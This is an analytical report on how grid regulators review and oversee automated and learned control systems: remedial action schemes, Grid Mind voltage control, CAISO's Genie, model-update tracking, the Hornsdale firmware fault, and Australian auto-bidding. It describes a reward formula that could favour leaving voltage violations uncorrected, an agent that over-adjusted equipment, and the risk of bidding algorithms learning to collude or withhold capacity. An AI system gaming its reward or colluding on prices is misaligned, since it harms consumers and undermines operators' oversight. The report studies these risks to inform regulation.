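PRC-012-2, the present standard, would probably have exposed the weakness of the San Onofre scheme. It requires a scheme's owner to show either that no single malfunction could trigger the scheme or that the grid would survive if one did. FERC and NERC simulated a false operation on an otherwise normal day and found that San Diego's grid was likely to collapse whenever the city's demand exceeded 3,500 MW, which had happened for 851 hours in 2010.

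The S Line scheme is a harder case because none of its components failed. It acted at its settings, so the single-component tests might have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, planners would have had to study how the S Line and San Onofre schemes interacted, using a simulation of a grid that had already lost several lines and transformers.

PRC-012-2 also initially classifies schemes that WECC had labeled local as limited impact. WECC based the local label on what would happen if a scheme failed to operate, but the S Line scheme caused damage by operating. The five-year evaluation must cover both possibilities, but an older scheme could have kept its limited-impact label until the 2026 deadline.

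Another weakness is that an owner can usually change a scheme's threshold without a new review if nothing else changes. A change to the scheme's logic requires new approval unless it corrects an error. On the S Line, the threshold for tripping the generators was only 20 MW below the one for tripping the line. Raising the generator threshold above the line threshold could have made the line trip first, with very different results for San Diego.

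### Whether a learned controller could pass

The standard's requirements do not forbid an owner from proposing a learned controller. Suppose the owner of the two-line scheme replaces its rule with a neural network that uses 20 measurements from around the grid to select which units to trip. The possible benefit is tripping fewer units when conditions allow.

This might not count as a remedial action scheme. The definition quoted by Henneberg and Erwin covers schemes that detect "predetermined system conditions", and an owner could argue that a network that works out for itself when to act doesn't fit. A coordinator might well reject that argument, but the schemes of 2011 show how much can depend on a classification.

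If the standard does apply, the most obvious difficulty is the functional test, which NERC describes as running the scheme with known grid conditions and expected results. The original rule depends only on whether the scheme is armed and whether each of two lines is open, so an engineer can test all eight combinations. If each of the network's 20 measurements can take ten levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and the owner can test only a sample. That sample may well miss the rare conditions that matter most.

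Other parts of the review also depend on somebody being able to state the scheme's logic. The coordinator has to verify that the scheme matches the right actions to the right conditions, and can learn little about that from a file of network weights. After an operation, the owner must determine whether the scheme responded as designed. Engineers could replay the measurements and confirm that the network gave the same output again, but they still wouldn't know whether it was the output they had wanted.

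Retraining the neural network probably counts as a change of logic, in which case every new version would need approval, which may take four months. Describing the new weights as adjusted settings would be a poor reading of the standard, since retraining can alter the network's response to every condition at once. A controller that keeps learning while in service seems incompatible with the review on either reading, because it would soon differ from the version the coordinator approved.

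Adding a second copy of the network would guard against broken hardware, but the copy would repeat the first one's mistakes.

The test for false operation is much easier to apply to a learned controller, because it depends mainly on what the controller can do. If the controller can trip at most three units, the coordinator can study the sudden loss of all three without knowing why the controller might trip them. The owner could also add a fixed rule that blocks any trip by the controller unless a line has opened, much as market access controls block oversized stock orders regardless of which program generated them. A conventional scheme could serve as a backup, tripping more units if the surviving line remained overloaded.

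A neural network with frozen weights and these operating limits could plausibly pass the coordinator's review, because the coordinator would mostly be approving the fixed parts. But the network could still interact dangerously with other schemes while staying within its limits, as the S Line scheme did in 2011. To check for a similar conflict, planners would need the owner or its vendor to give them the actual network, so they could run it in their grid simulations alongside every other scheme nearby.

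Reliability coordinators may also need outside help to judge such a proposal. The standard allows this, but they remain responsible for the review. NERC has published a paper on AI in real-time operations, and its draft *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the main subjects of its work for the next three years. The draft also postpones the ten-year reviews of existing standards until NERC has overhauled its process for writing standards.

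## Learning systems in grid control rooms

Grid operators are bringing learning systems into their control rooms, mostly to advise staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes software that gives staff recommendations when they have to decide quickly. Two other systems have been described more boldly. Grid Mind, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, calculated new voltage setpoints for power plants every five minutes. Genie, in California, processes requests to take grid equipment out of service. Neither seems to have controlled the grid in the work its developers have described, though Grid Mind came much closer.

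### How Grid Mind chooses voltages

GEIRI North America, a California research institute owned by the Chinese utility State Grid, developed Grid Mind. (Argonne National Laboratory's research assistant GridMind is unrelated.) The institute installed a version in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary in November 2019, according to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020). This version covered the high-voltage network around the city of Zhangjiagang, which had 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants.

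Each generator has a regulator that works to hold its voltage at a setpoint. Engineers usually write grid voltages as a fraction of the nominal value. In Jiangsu the aim was to keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07, or about 213 to 235 kilovolts on a 220-kilovolt line, without loading any line above its rating.

Within those limits, the system tried to reduce the energy the lines lose as heat. These losses grow with the square of the current, and a higher voltage can deliver the same power with less current. Raising the voltage by 2 percent cuts the current by about 2 percent and the losses by about 4 percent. A controller that reduces losses may therefore push voltages towards their upper limit, which leaves less room if something else then raises the voltage.

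The control centre's main monitoring software, called an energy management system, gave Grid Mind a snapshot of the grid every five minutes. Grid Mind's neural network used the size and timing of the voltages across the grid and the power flowing on each line to calculate a voltage setpoint for each of five power plants. Grid Mind could not switch lines or shut down generators.

The neural network was trained by reinforcement learning. It proposed setpoints, a conventional program calculated the resulting voltages and flows, and a formula scored the outcome. Breaking a voltage or line limit lowered the score, but nothing inside the network prevented it from proposing setpoints that would do so.

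The scoring formula that Diao and colleagues print can give a neural network a better score for leaving a voltage too high than for correcting it, although operators would normally want it corrected. If no limit is broken, the formula awards more than 50 points for reducing losses and deducts 100 for raising them by 2 percent or more. Suppose one substation on the 220-kilovolt grid is at 240 kilovolts, almost 5 kilovolts above the limit. The penalty is about 1.2 points if the formula uses kilovolts, and far less if it uses fractions of the nominal voltage. If correcting the voltage raised losses by 2 percent, the neural network would lose 100 points.

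This may have made little difference in practice, because in the tests, correcting a voltage almost always reduced losses too. The code may also differ from the printed formula. Still, a reviewer could find the problem by reading one equation, without understanding the trained network.

### What the tests measured

The first published test of Grid Mind was much easier than it looked. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard model of a small grid with 14 connection points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the test and found that the agent had learned two sets of setpoints that worked for every scenario. Voltages on the model never fell too low, even at the heaviest load, and three generators started above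 the maximum permitted voltage. The agent mainly had to lower those generators' voltages, which a short fixed rule could have done.

The Jiangsu tests are more informative because they used snapshots of a working grid. Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. Voltages were outside their limits in 1,019 of them, and the agent's setpoints corrected the problem completely in 1,014 and partly in the other five. Across the whole set, the agent produced valid setpoints 99.41 percent of the time and reduced line losses by an average of 3.6 percent.

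These are good results, but they come from simulation. For each snapshot, the conventional program calculated what would have happened if the plants had adopted the agent's setpoints. The paper doesn't report voltages or losses measured on the grid after a plant changed its setpoint on the agent's instruction.

There are also some problems with the data:

- Six winter weeks don't include a summer peak.
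- A snapshot every five minutes for those 42 days would have given about 12,100, so roughly 40 percent are missing. The developers trained only on snapshots for which the conventional program could find a solution, which may explain part of the gap. If so, the missing snapshots could include some of the most difficult conditions.
- The developers made extra copies of the data and shuffled them before setting aside a fifth for testing. If they shuffled the copies together, most test snapshots also appeared in the training set.

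The remaining 0.59 percent would matter more if the system ran the grid. At 288 snapshots a day, it amounts to between one and two invalid proposals daily. Diao and colleagues don't describe what was wrong with them, so it is hard to tell whether they would have been dangerous.

The claimed financial savings also look high. *Learning to Operate Distribution Grids with Extreme Penetration of Renewables* (Shi, 2023) describes a pilot whose dates and size match the one in Jiangsu and puts its value at several million dollars a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, $3 million buys 50,000 megawatt-hours, or an average of 5.7 megawatts over a year. If that is 3.7 percent of the losses, the network was losing about 154 megawatts, more than 4 percent of its peak load of 3,500 megawatts. This seems like a lot for the high-voltage lines around one city. The estimate may be based on a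 larger area or a higher price.

### Whether Grid Mind acted or advised

Grid Mind was probably not yet operating in a closed loop, although Diao and colleagues write that the agent adjusts the setpoints of 12 generators every five minutes. In the same paper, they call the software a prototype and describe the difficulty of connecting it to the control centre without interrupting existing operations. They also mention a separate pilot, still under way in 2020, that would apply AI voltage control "in a closed-loop form". The developers are unlikely to have presented this as a new step if Grid Mind had already been setting the generators' voltages.

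The developers' earlier plans also put a check between the agent and the grid. In Shi and Wang's *Grid Mind* (2019), the agent suggests an action and its expected result, and a supervisor verifies the suggestion before it is carried out. They don't specify whether the supervisor is a person or a program. They expected Grid Mind to assist operators in the medium term and to become the core of a robot that operates the grid in the long term. Duan, another developer, describes it in a document also titled *Grid Mind* as supporting operators in taking control actions.

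Shi's later diagram of the pilot shows the agent's setpoints going through a power-flow calculation, then a comparison with the existing voltage control. Grid Mind therefore probably ran in shadow mode, processing live data and calculating setpoints while other controls ran the grid. Operators may have followed some of its suggestions, but the developers don't report how many, or what happened when they did.

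The closed-loop pilot was a more consequential decision to delegate control. Within a small zone, the agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors, which raise or lower the local voltage. Limiting the zone limits the possible damage, much as handing over only a few cooling units at a time does. Shi's 2023 slides cover the generator-voltage work but give no results for this pilot.

It is also unclear who could have refused the deployment. The Jiangsu subsidiary paid for the research, supplied the data and hosted the software, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper. State Grid was the parent company of both the developer and the operator. Diao and colleagues don't mention an independent review.

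More recent Chinese systems may no longer require an operator's approval, but clear evidence is scarce. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports a new pilot in another province. "Adaptive dispatch" could mean software that sends orders to power plants or software that updates its recommendations as conditions change, so the name alone doesn't establish that State Grid has dropped the approval requirement.

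#### Tests of operators' concerns

Operators elsewhere have asked what a voltage-control agent would do when its information about the grid is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with ISO New England, the grid operator for six US states, to test this and several other concerns in *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*.

Researchers trained agents on models with deliberate errors of up to 20 percent in the electrical properties of the lines, then tested them on accurate models. The agents still corrected voltages quickly, although losses sometimes rose. Another agent was trained on a simplified model of the New England grid with some lines out of service. When the researchers tested it on ten new combinations of line outages, it corrected every voltage violation in one step. This is encouraging because a controller in use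 would face unfamiliar conditions, but the researchers chose the outages and ran everything in simulation.

The study's most useful result for a reviewer may be about an agent that made too many adjustments. The agent could adjust 17 transformers, and when it had no reward for restraint, it adjusted all of them in 2,605 of 10,000 test cases. Each adjustment wears the equipment, so operators prefer to adjust as few transformers as possible. The agent made fewer adjustments once the researchers rewarded it for leaving equipment alone. Its original behaviour stayed within the voltage limits, so a check of those limits alone would not have caught the problem.

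Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe practical deployment of such agents as "nascent". *RL2Grid* (2025), which presents a set of test problems designed with grid operators in France, Germany and Britain, is more pessimistic. It reports that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the uncertainty, long planning horizons and hard physical limits of real grids. The two assessments are compatible, because holding voltages steady is a narrower task than managing a whole network.

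### Genie and California's outage requests

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the grid for about 80 percent of the state. Power companies must ask it before taking a line or generator out of service, and it handles hundreds of planned and unplanned outages a day. Staff read each request, look up past outages and operating procedures, enter data into the grid software, and calculate the effect on reliability and the market.

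Genie, from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI), takes over some of the reading. Latitude Media described four of its functions in July 2025, when CAISO was testing them one at a time:

- One AI agent picks out important terms in requests and in the free-text notes attached to them, using CAISO's own dictionary, and flags possible discrepancies.
- Another finds past outages that involved similar equipment, locations or procedures.
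- Genie can also search hundreds of operating documents for the passages most relevant to a request.
- At night it compiles summaries for operators in different departments.

OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that California would become the first state to actively manage power outages with AI. However, he described Genie as making the control room's existing work easier rather than really making predictions. Staff still vet and process the requests. No published account says that Genie has write access to a breaker, line or generator, so it seems to operate in advisory mode.

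An advisory system can still contribute to a bad decision by leaving something out. Suppose a company asks to disconnect a line for maintenance, and a note at the bottom of the request says that a nearby transformer will be off for the same two days. If Genie misses the transformer, the operator might calculate the effect of losing only the line. The calculation would be correct and the operator would have full authority over the decision, but they would approve the request without knowing about the transformer outage, which should have changed their decision.

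Thakur gives the example of Genie narrowing hundreds of documents to the three that matter for a request. If Genie omitted an essential document for 1 percent of requests, then with 200 requests a day it would do so twice daily. An operator who has saved an hour by not searching is unlikely to notice the omission. Staff could best measure the omission rate by searching by hand for a random sample of requests and comparing the results with Genie's.

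CAISO planned to measure success first by the time staff spend reviewing outages, and in July 2025 it was still working out how long reviews took without Genie. Review time is easy to measure, but it would fall even if the software were missing things. The pilot also included accuracy checks. OATI tested the agents on artificial cases, and CAISO's staff planned to validate each agent before combining them. Thakur's reason was that AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements.

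It is unclear how far the project has moved into daily use. In July 2025, the plan was to make Genie available in CAISO's outage management software by December. A 2026 conference listing, DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, calls the project an "industry-defining leap" but doesn't establish that operators now rely on it. During the pilot, one of CAISO's senior advisers said he didn't want to overhype the project, though he expected AI agents to do much more in future.

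### What a final say can protect against

NERC's November 2024 paper on AI in real-time operations says that operators should make the final decision on actions an AI system proposes. The paper is guidance, so NERC can't penalise a utility for ignoring it, whereas it could penalise one for switching on a remedial action scheme without approval. NERC doesn't appear to have followed the paper with a mandatory standard specifically for AI in control rooms, but its draft standards plan for 2027 to 2029 lists AI tools as a topic.

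An operator's final say is most useful when the operator can check the proposal without relying on the system that made it. Grid Mind's output would suit this fairly well, because an operator could run its five setpoints through a conventional power-flow calculation to see whether any voltage would leave its limits. The check could still be wrong if the grid model were wrong.

Genie is harder to check because it mainly selects information. An operator can reject a recommendation that looks wrong, but would have to repeat the search to discover a missing document, which would remove most of the benefit of using Genie. Operators may therefore be less likely to catch Genie's mistakes, even though it has less access to the grid.

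Giving operators the final say does not help where relays must act in a fraction of a second, as in the fixed-logic protection schemes that reliability coordinators review in advance.

### Updates that change the advice

An operator may spend several months learning when to trust an AI tool, only for the vendor to change the model. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, argues that utilities can miss such a change because it doesn't necessarily go through their normal approval process. They can also miss a new feature that a vendor turns on in an approved product, or a new data source that an employee connects to a tool.

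CIP-010-4, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, requires utilities to keep a baseline for the more important regulated systems. The baseline records the operating system or firmware, installed software and its versions, custom software, network-accessible ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change from it. The baseline has no separate entry for an AI model's weights, its instructions or the data it reads.

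Whether the standard catches an update therefore depends on how the vendor delivers it:

| Change | Likely effect on the baseline |
|---|---|
| The vendor puts a new model in a numbered software release | The recorded version changes, so the utility must authorise it |
| The vendor replaces the model file but keeps the same version number | Possibly none, depending on whether the utility records the file as software |
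| The vendor updates a model on its own servers | None if the utility's installed software stays the same |
| An employee connects the tool to a new source of data | Possibly none, unless the connection requires new software or opens a port |

Ampyx Cyber is therefore right that CIP-010 misses some updates, but its argument is too broad if it suggests that CIP-010 misses all of them. The update in the first row of the table, for example, is an ordinary software change, which CIP-010 covers.

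When a change alters the baseline, CIP-010 requires the utility to check that its cybersecurity controls still work, but not to test whether the tool's advice is still good. Suppose a voltage tool recommends 1.03 per unit before an update and 1.06 for the same situation afterwards. The utility could authorise the new version, confirm that passwords, ports and logging still work, and comply with the standard without learning that the recommendation had changed.

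Some tools will also fall outside the standard. NERC's cybersecurity rules focus on systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A program that helps staff assess next week's outages probably isn't covered, although it could be, depending on how a utility connects it. Genie runs in OATI's data centres, so CAISO would presumably rely on its contract with OATI, rather than on a CIP-010 baseline, to find out about a new model.

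Frequent updates make a learning system harder to review. In Jiangsu, the developers retrained Grid Mind in several parallel processes and updated it twice a week, or about 100 times a year, to keep up with changes on the grid. If reviewing each version took even a week, the reviewer would fall behind immediately, and so would have to approve the retraining procedure and a set of automatic tests instead of every version.

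Such tests can be simple. Before a new version goes live, a utility could run it on several hundred past cases and compare its answers with the old version's. For a voltage tool, engineers would look at any setpoint that differed by more than a chosen amount. For Genie, they could look at requests where the new version selected different documents. The comparison would show people where the tool's behaviour had changed and give them a reason to delay the new version, though it wouldn't prove that the new version was better.

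*AI in the Control Room*, by HSI, a company that trains grid operators, warns that current cybersecurity standards were not written for systems that learn on their own or are updated often. It suggests that utilities decide who approves the models and how to track their updates. Until a standard requires this, a utility may be best able to refuse an update if its purchase contract guarantees advance notice and the right to keep the old version.

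### Reconstructing what happened

Even after a good approval process, utilities need records of what an AI system does. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports an expert's remark that most utilities couldn't work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what actions it had taken, or why. This is one person's judgement, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. The claim is plausible for tools that utilities bought as office software and then began to use in operations.

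A useful record for a system like Grid Mind would contain the snapshot it read, the model version, the setpoints it proposed and what the operator did with them. Engineers could replay the decision from this record, unless the vendor had replaced the model and kept no copy. A record for Genie would also need to include the documents Genie left out, or at least a way to repeat the search as it stood that day.

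The last part of the expert's complaint is much harder to fix. A complete log can show what inputs a neural network received and what it did, but usually not why it produced one setpoint rather than another. Regulators are starting to ask about these systems anyway. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the state's regulators have begun auditing utilities' use of AI and believe it brings new risks to critical infrastructure.

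## The Hornsdale battery and automated bidding in Australia

With Grid Mind and Genie, people or other controls seem to have taken the final step. In Australia's wholesale electricity market, however, software has for years written the bids that determine when large batteries charge and discharge. The best-known example is the Hornsdale Power Reserve in South Australia, whose owner went to court over a fault that began with a software update in 2019.

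The battery was built after a blackout across the whole of South Australia in September 2016. According to Neoen's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Expansion HPRX Operations Report H1 2023* (2023), the state government chose Tesla and Neoen, a renewable-energy company, to supply it. The original battery could deliver 100 MW and store 129 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough for about 77 minutes at full output. A later expansion made it half as large again. Green Building Africa reported that Neoen could trade with 30 MW and 119 MWh of the original capacity. The remaining 70 MW of power, but only 10 MWh of energy, was set aside.

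### How a battery earns money

The owner of a grid battery can buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Suppose the owner buys 100 MWh at A$40 per MWh, for A$4,000, and the battery loses 15 percent of the energy in charging and discharging. Selling the remaining 85 MWh at A$120 per MWh brings in A$10,200, a margin of A$6,200 before other costs. Wholesale prices can also fall below zero, and the owner is then paid to charge the battery.

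The other source of income is payment for standing ready. The Australian grid runs at 50 hertz, and when a large power station trips, the frequency starts to fall. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) pays batteries and generators to be available to respond within seconds, whether or not anything goes wrong, under arrangements called frequency control ancillary services (FCAS). These payments once made up most of batteries' earnings in these markets, but by 2025 energy trading brought in about 80 percent, according to PV Tech's *Renewables growth eases pressure in Australia’s wholesale electricity market, AER finds*.

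### How a bid becomes an instruction

The National Electricity Market covers Australia's eastern and southern states. AEMC's *Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the commission that writes the rules, explains how the market's auction works. Each generator offers quantities of power at ten different prices. AEMO, the market operator, stacks the offers from cheapest to most expensive until they meet demand, subject to the limits of the network. The last offer it needs sets the price for everyone in the region. AEMO repeats this every five minutes and sends each participant a dispatch instruction.

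The ten prices are final at 12:30 pm on the day before, but participants can move quantities between them until dispatch, a process called rebidding. A battery has ten more prices for charging. All twenty prices must lie between a floor of –A$1,000 per MWh and a cap, which rose to A$20,300 in July 2025, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *State of the energy market 2025* (2025).

Suppose a region needs 1,000 MW for the next five minutes. Other generators offer 900 MW at A$80 or less, and a gas plant offers 200 MW at A$150. A 100 MW battery is fully charged, and its bidding software has to choose a price band.

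| Software offers the battery's 100 MW at | AEMO meets the last 100 MW from | Price for everyone | What the battery does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$120 | The battery | A$120 | Discharges at full power |
| A$300 | The gas plant | A$150 | Nothing |

The software moved one number from the A$120 band to the A$300 band, which kept the battery idle and raised the regional price by A$30 without anyone sending the battery a separate command. Charging works the same way. If the software bids to charge at any price up to A$40 and the market clears at A$30, AEMO instructs the battery to charge.

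A full battery of Hornsdale's original size can discharge at 100 MW for about 15 five-minute intervals, using about 8.3 MWh in each. Whether to sell now at A$120 or save the energy for six o'clock depends on a forecast of whether the price will reach A$300 then.

### What Autobidder does at Hornsdale

Guidehouse Insights' *Tesla's Autobidder Platform Is One Example of a New Energy Future* confirms that the Hornsdale battery uses Tesla's bidding software, Autobidder. Tesla's *Autobidder* page describes it as forecasting energy prices, demand and generation, then using the forecasts to make bids and dispatch the battery. The software runs on Tesla's cloud, and a team of Tesla engineers oversees its performance.

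The Hornsdale battery operates in a closed control loop that includes an auction. The bidding software reads the battery's state and the market data, then submits a bid to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO). AEMO chooses among the bids but doesn't decide what the battery should offer, and the battery follows the instruction AEMO sends back. Neoen owns the battery through a company, also called Hornsdale Power Reserve, which is responsible for the bids under the market rules. Tesla supplied both the equipment and the bidding software.

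In a submission to the regulator, Tesla (2026) rejects the idea that such software has unchecked autonomy. Owners set price thresholds, limits on how full or empty the battery may get, and priorities between competing goals. At Hornsdale the software must also respect the government contract while it trades. These limits are settings in the bidding software, so a fault in that software could defeat them. The cooling trials had a stronger safeguard, a separate local controller that could refuse a command.

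Some checks are outside the software. The price cap and floor apply to every bid, and AEMO's dispatch calculation keeps the expected flow on each line within its limit. AEMO's computers reject bids in the wrong format. A correctly formatted bid can pass all of these checks and still waste the battery's energy or commit the battery to something it can't do.

### The 2019 firmware update

Hornsdale made promises of the second kind for almost four months. The most complete short account is CommBar Matters' *HPR penalised $900,000 for contraventions relating to provision of back-up services*, a barristers' note on the Federal Court's 2022 judgment.

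The setting at fault was the battery's droop, which determines how strongly the battery responds to a change in frequency. When Hornsdale registered, it agreed to a droop of 1.7 percent, meaning that a 1.7 percent change in frequency would produce a response equal to the battery's full capacity. At 10:05 am on 23 July 2019, Tesla, under contract to help operate and maintain the battery, updated the battery's firmware. The update raised the droop to 3.7 percent, which weakened the battery's response.

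The effect is easy to estimate if the battery begins to respond once the frequency leaves its normal band of 49.85 to 50.15 hertz:

response = capacity × (deviation beyond the band ÷ 50) ÷ droop

At 49.5 hertz, the frequency is 0.35 hertz outside the band. For a 100 MW battery, a droop of 1.7 percent then gives 41 MW, the amount Hornsdale was offering. A droop of 3.7 percent gives 19 MW, but Hornsdale continued to offer 41 MW and AEMO continued to pay for it.

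On 9 October the Kogan Creek coal plant in Queensland tripped and the battery delivered less than its operator had promised. AEMO learned of the problem from this event and later asked the regulator to take Hornsdale to court, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services*. Tesla corrected the setting on 14 November.

#### Who knew, and who paid

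The court accepted that the breaches were inadvertent and that Hornsdale acted immediately once it became aware of them. It also considered Hornsdale's failure to monitor the battery's performance adequately. Five weeks passed between the Kogan Creek trip and the correction, so Hornsdale probably didn't recognise the fault straight away. It is unclear from CommBar Matters' account whether anyone at Tesla realised in July that the update had altered the droop.

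The court ordered Hornsdale to pay a penalty of A$900,000, which the company and the regulator had jointly proposed. AER chair Clare Savage said the penalty sent an important message to the whole market as many new operators were joining it. Hornsdale also repaid A$3.38 million, or 53 percent, of the A$6.43 million that AEMO had paid it for these services. That share is close to the 54 percent shortfall calculated with the formula, though the parties may have reached the figure another way.

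One wrong setting caused breaches in nearly all of the roughly 32,800 five-minute intervals between 23 July and 14 November, usually for several reserve services at once. This repetition explains the high totals of 185,738 dispatch instructions that the battery could not have followed in full and 32,602 trading intervals in which it could not have met its offers.

Hornsdale's bids were wrong only because the battery's droop setting had changed. If Autobidder generated the offers in 2019, as seems likely, then one supplier was responsible for both the firmware and the bidding software, yet the two remained inconsistent for 114 days. An automatic comparison of the droop setting with the registered value would have exposed the fault on the first morning.

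### What the approvals covered

AEMO had to approve the battery before it could sell reserve services, and its review covered the droop setting that later went wrong. Aurecon's *Hornsdale Power Reserve Year 1 Technical and Market Impact Case Study* shows that the approved battery worked in August 2018, when its output closely tracked a major frequency disturbance. The weakness was that Tesla could change the droop setting after approval without having to test the battery again.

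Connecting a battery to the grid involves separate tests, as reports on newer batteries describe. At Darlington Point in New South Wales, the developer agreed a plan with AEMO and the network company Transgrid that combined computer studies of the power system, commissioning tests and continued monitoring, according to Edify Energy's *Darlington Point Energy Storage System Operations Report 1* (2024). AGL's *Broken Hill BESS Lessons Learnt Report 2* (2024) records that the owner of the Broken Hill battery had to pass tests at successive "hold points" before AEMO and Transgrid let it operate commercially without restrictions at 50 MW.

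These tests show how the equipment behaves electrically. There is no sign that they, or Hornsdale's registration, covered how software would choose its bids. The strongest evidence that they did not is from 2026, when the regulator's consultation raised the possibility of certifying bidding software. Tesla opposed adding this requirement to the rules, and it probably would not have objected to it as a new burden if registration already included it.

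An owner could therefore replace a human trader with Autobidder, or one version of Autobidder with the next, without review by anyone who could block the change. The North American standard for grid protection schemes, by contrast, usually requires new approval when a scheme's logic changes.

### The growth of automated bidding

The regulator defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm to set at least one part of a bid with little or no human involvement, so software that only follows fixed rules counts. By this definition, auto-bidding now accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids from batteries and renewable generators, according to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026).

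The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) shows how quickly this happened, and PV Tech reports how often batteries set the price.

| | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebids from all participants | 5.4 million (2020) | 73 million |
| Rebids for batteries | 2.6 million (2020) | 49 million |
| Bids per generating unit | About 23,000 (2020) | About 189,000 |
| Batteries' share of bids to buy or sell energy | 29% (2021) | 73% |
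| Share of the time that batteries set the price | About 1% (2021) | 16.3% |

The average unit submits 189,000 bids a year, or about one every three minutes, which is too many for a trader to approve individually. Each rebid must include a reason that the Australian Energy Regulator can verify, and the regulator says the volume of bids makes the market much harder to monitor.

Bidding-software suppliers argue that most of the growth in rebidding is necessary. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) explains that its Mosaic system can update a battery's availability every five minutes for the rest of the trading horizon, because a small change in the price forecast alters the whole plan. The rules require participants to keep this information current. That is a good reason to rebid often, but Modo Energy (2025) compared Australian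 batteries and found that revenue depended on the accuracy of forecasts, not on the frequency of rebids.

### The effect on prices

Batteries have probably lowered prices overall, though not at every moment. The AER attributes part of the fall in evening prices in 2025 to new batteries, which offered power more cheaply than the gas and hydro plants they displaced. The gap between the prices at which batteries buy and sell shrank by 85 percent in a year, to A$51 per MWh in the second quarter of 2026, according to Energy-Storage.news' *One market into many*. In the third quarter, South Australia's average price was A$76 per MWh, down from A$124 a year earlier. AER's *Monitoring performance and analysing trends* lists cheaper battery power, higher renewable output and fewer extreme price events among the causes.

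The figures for mid-2025 look worse. RenewEconomy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion* reports that in the June quarter, batteries set an average price of A$478 per MWh when they were the marginal supplier, almost three times the average for gas. Some of that difference is expected because owners save batteries for the most expensive hours. The algorithms may not have caused the high prices either. Fluence says that on several volatile days that June, traders stepped in, restricted the price bands and rebid less often than usual. Fluence has an interest in stressing human control, but the regulator could check the claim against bidding records.

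The effect of automation alone on prices is much harder to determine. Batteries trade almost entirely through bidding software, according to WattClarity's *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets*, so there is no comparable group of manually traded batteries. The price changes above reflect the combined effect of adding batteries and software.

#### Keeping a battery out of the market

The AER did find one worrying pattern related to ownership. It compared seven large batteries in New South Wales during 2025, two whose owners had no other generation in the market and five owned by companies with much larger portfolios. When supply was tightest, the two standalone batteries had 60 percent of their capacity on offer below the market price, compared with 35 percent for the other five.

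To see why a large company might do this, suppose the battery's owner in the earlier example also has 500 MW of the cheaper generation. Raising the battery's bid from A$120 to A$300 per MWh costs the owner A$1,000 in battery sales over five minutes. But its other plants earn A$30 more per MWh, an extra A$1,250 in total, and the battery is still full.

The regulator calls this economic withholding, which is not necessarily illegal. It also accepts that a company may have an innocent reason to hold a battery back, in case one of its power stations fails. With only seven batteries, differences between sites could matter too. Either way, bidding software would carry out its owner's strategy, so a review of the code alone might find nothing wrong.

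#### Whether bidding programs could collude

AEMC's staff worry about a subtler problem, in which programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. In the example with the battery at A$120, suppose the cheaper generators each moved 2 percent of their output into a high price band. This would withdraw 18 MW, so AEMO would need the gas plant and the price would rise to A$150. The generators would sell 2 percent less at a price 25 percent higher. The gain is unusually easy because demand in the example is right at the threshold for needing the gas plant, but programs that try small changes every five minutes are well placed to find such thresholds.

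The evidence that algorithms can learn to collude comes from outside Australia's electricity market. The AEMC paper cites simulations in which learning programs settled on high prices without communicating, and a study of German petrol stations, where average margins rose 9 percent after sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The AER treats collusion in the electricity market as a risk but has not reported a case. Many generators would gain less from collusion because they have sold much of their output in advance at fixed prices.

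Fluence argues that collusion is unlikely because Mosaic uses machine learning only to forecast prices. An optimiser then chooses bids within the trader's strategy, the market rules and the battery's physical limits. Fluence considers reinforcement learning impractical for bidding because it can't reliably enforce such limits. However, developers can put fixed limits around a learning system, as the trial in two commercial buildings showed, and a limit on how often a battery may cycle does not stop prices from drifting upwards. Fluence's stronger point is that traders choose the price bands and the strategy, which leaves less for the software to work out.

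Shared software is a more immediate concern. A supplier that bids for several competing owners could treat their batteries as one block, and the AER names this as a possible route to collusion. Neoen, Hornsdale's owner, partly agrees, warning in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) of harm to the market if too many assets rely on the same software without barriers between them. Tesla replies that Autobidder can't coordinate with others without explicit human input, and has offered to show regulators how it works. Modo Energy found that batteries using the same bidding software can earn very different returns, which is mildly reassuring, although differences between sites could also explain this.

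### What the regulator can require

The AER began revising its bidding guideline in March 2026 but postponed the work in June to wait for a related change to the market rules. In its August bulletin, which is guidance without legal force, the AER asks owners to vet suppliers, audit them regularly and track software updates. It considers a system riskier if bids go straight to AEMO and the owner cannot check or change them. The owner remains liable for every bid, and a supplier involved in a breach can be liable as well.

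The industry resisted stronger requirements. Tesla argued that certifying each release would require modelling every possible market outcome, and that waiting for an outside certifier could delay urgent fixes. Its developers already run tests whenever they change the code. In its *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), the Australian Financial Markets Association instead urged regulators to draw on experience in finance, where automated share trading already faces mandatory controls.

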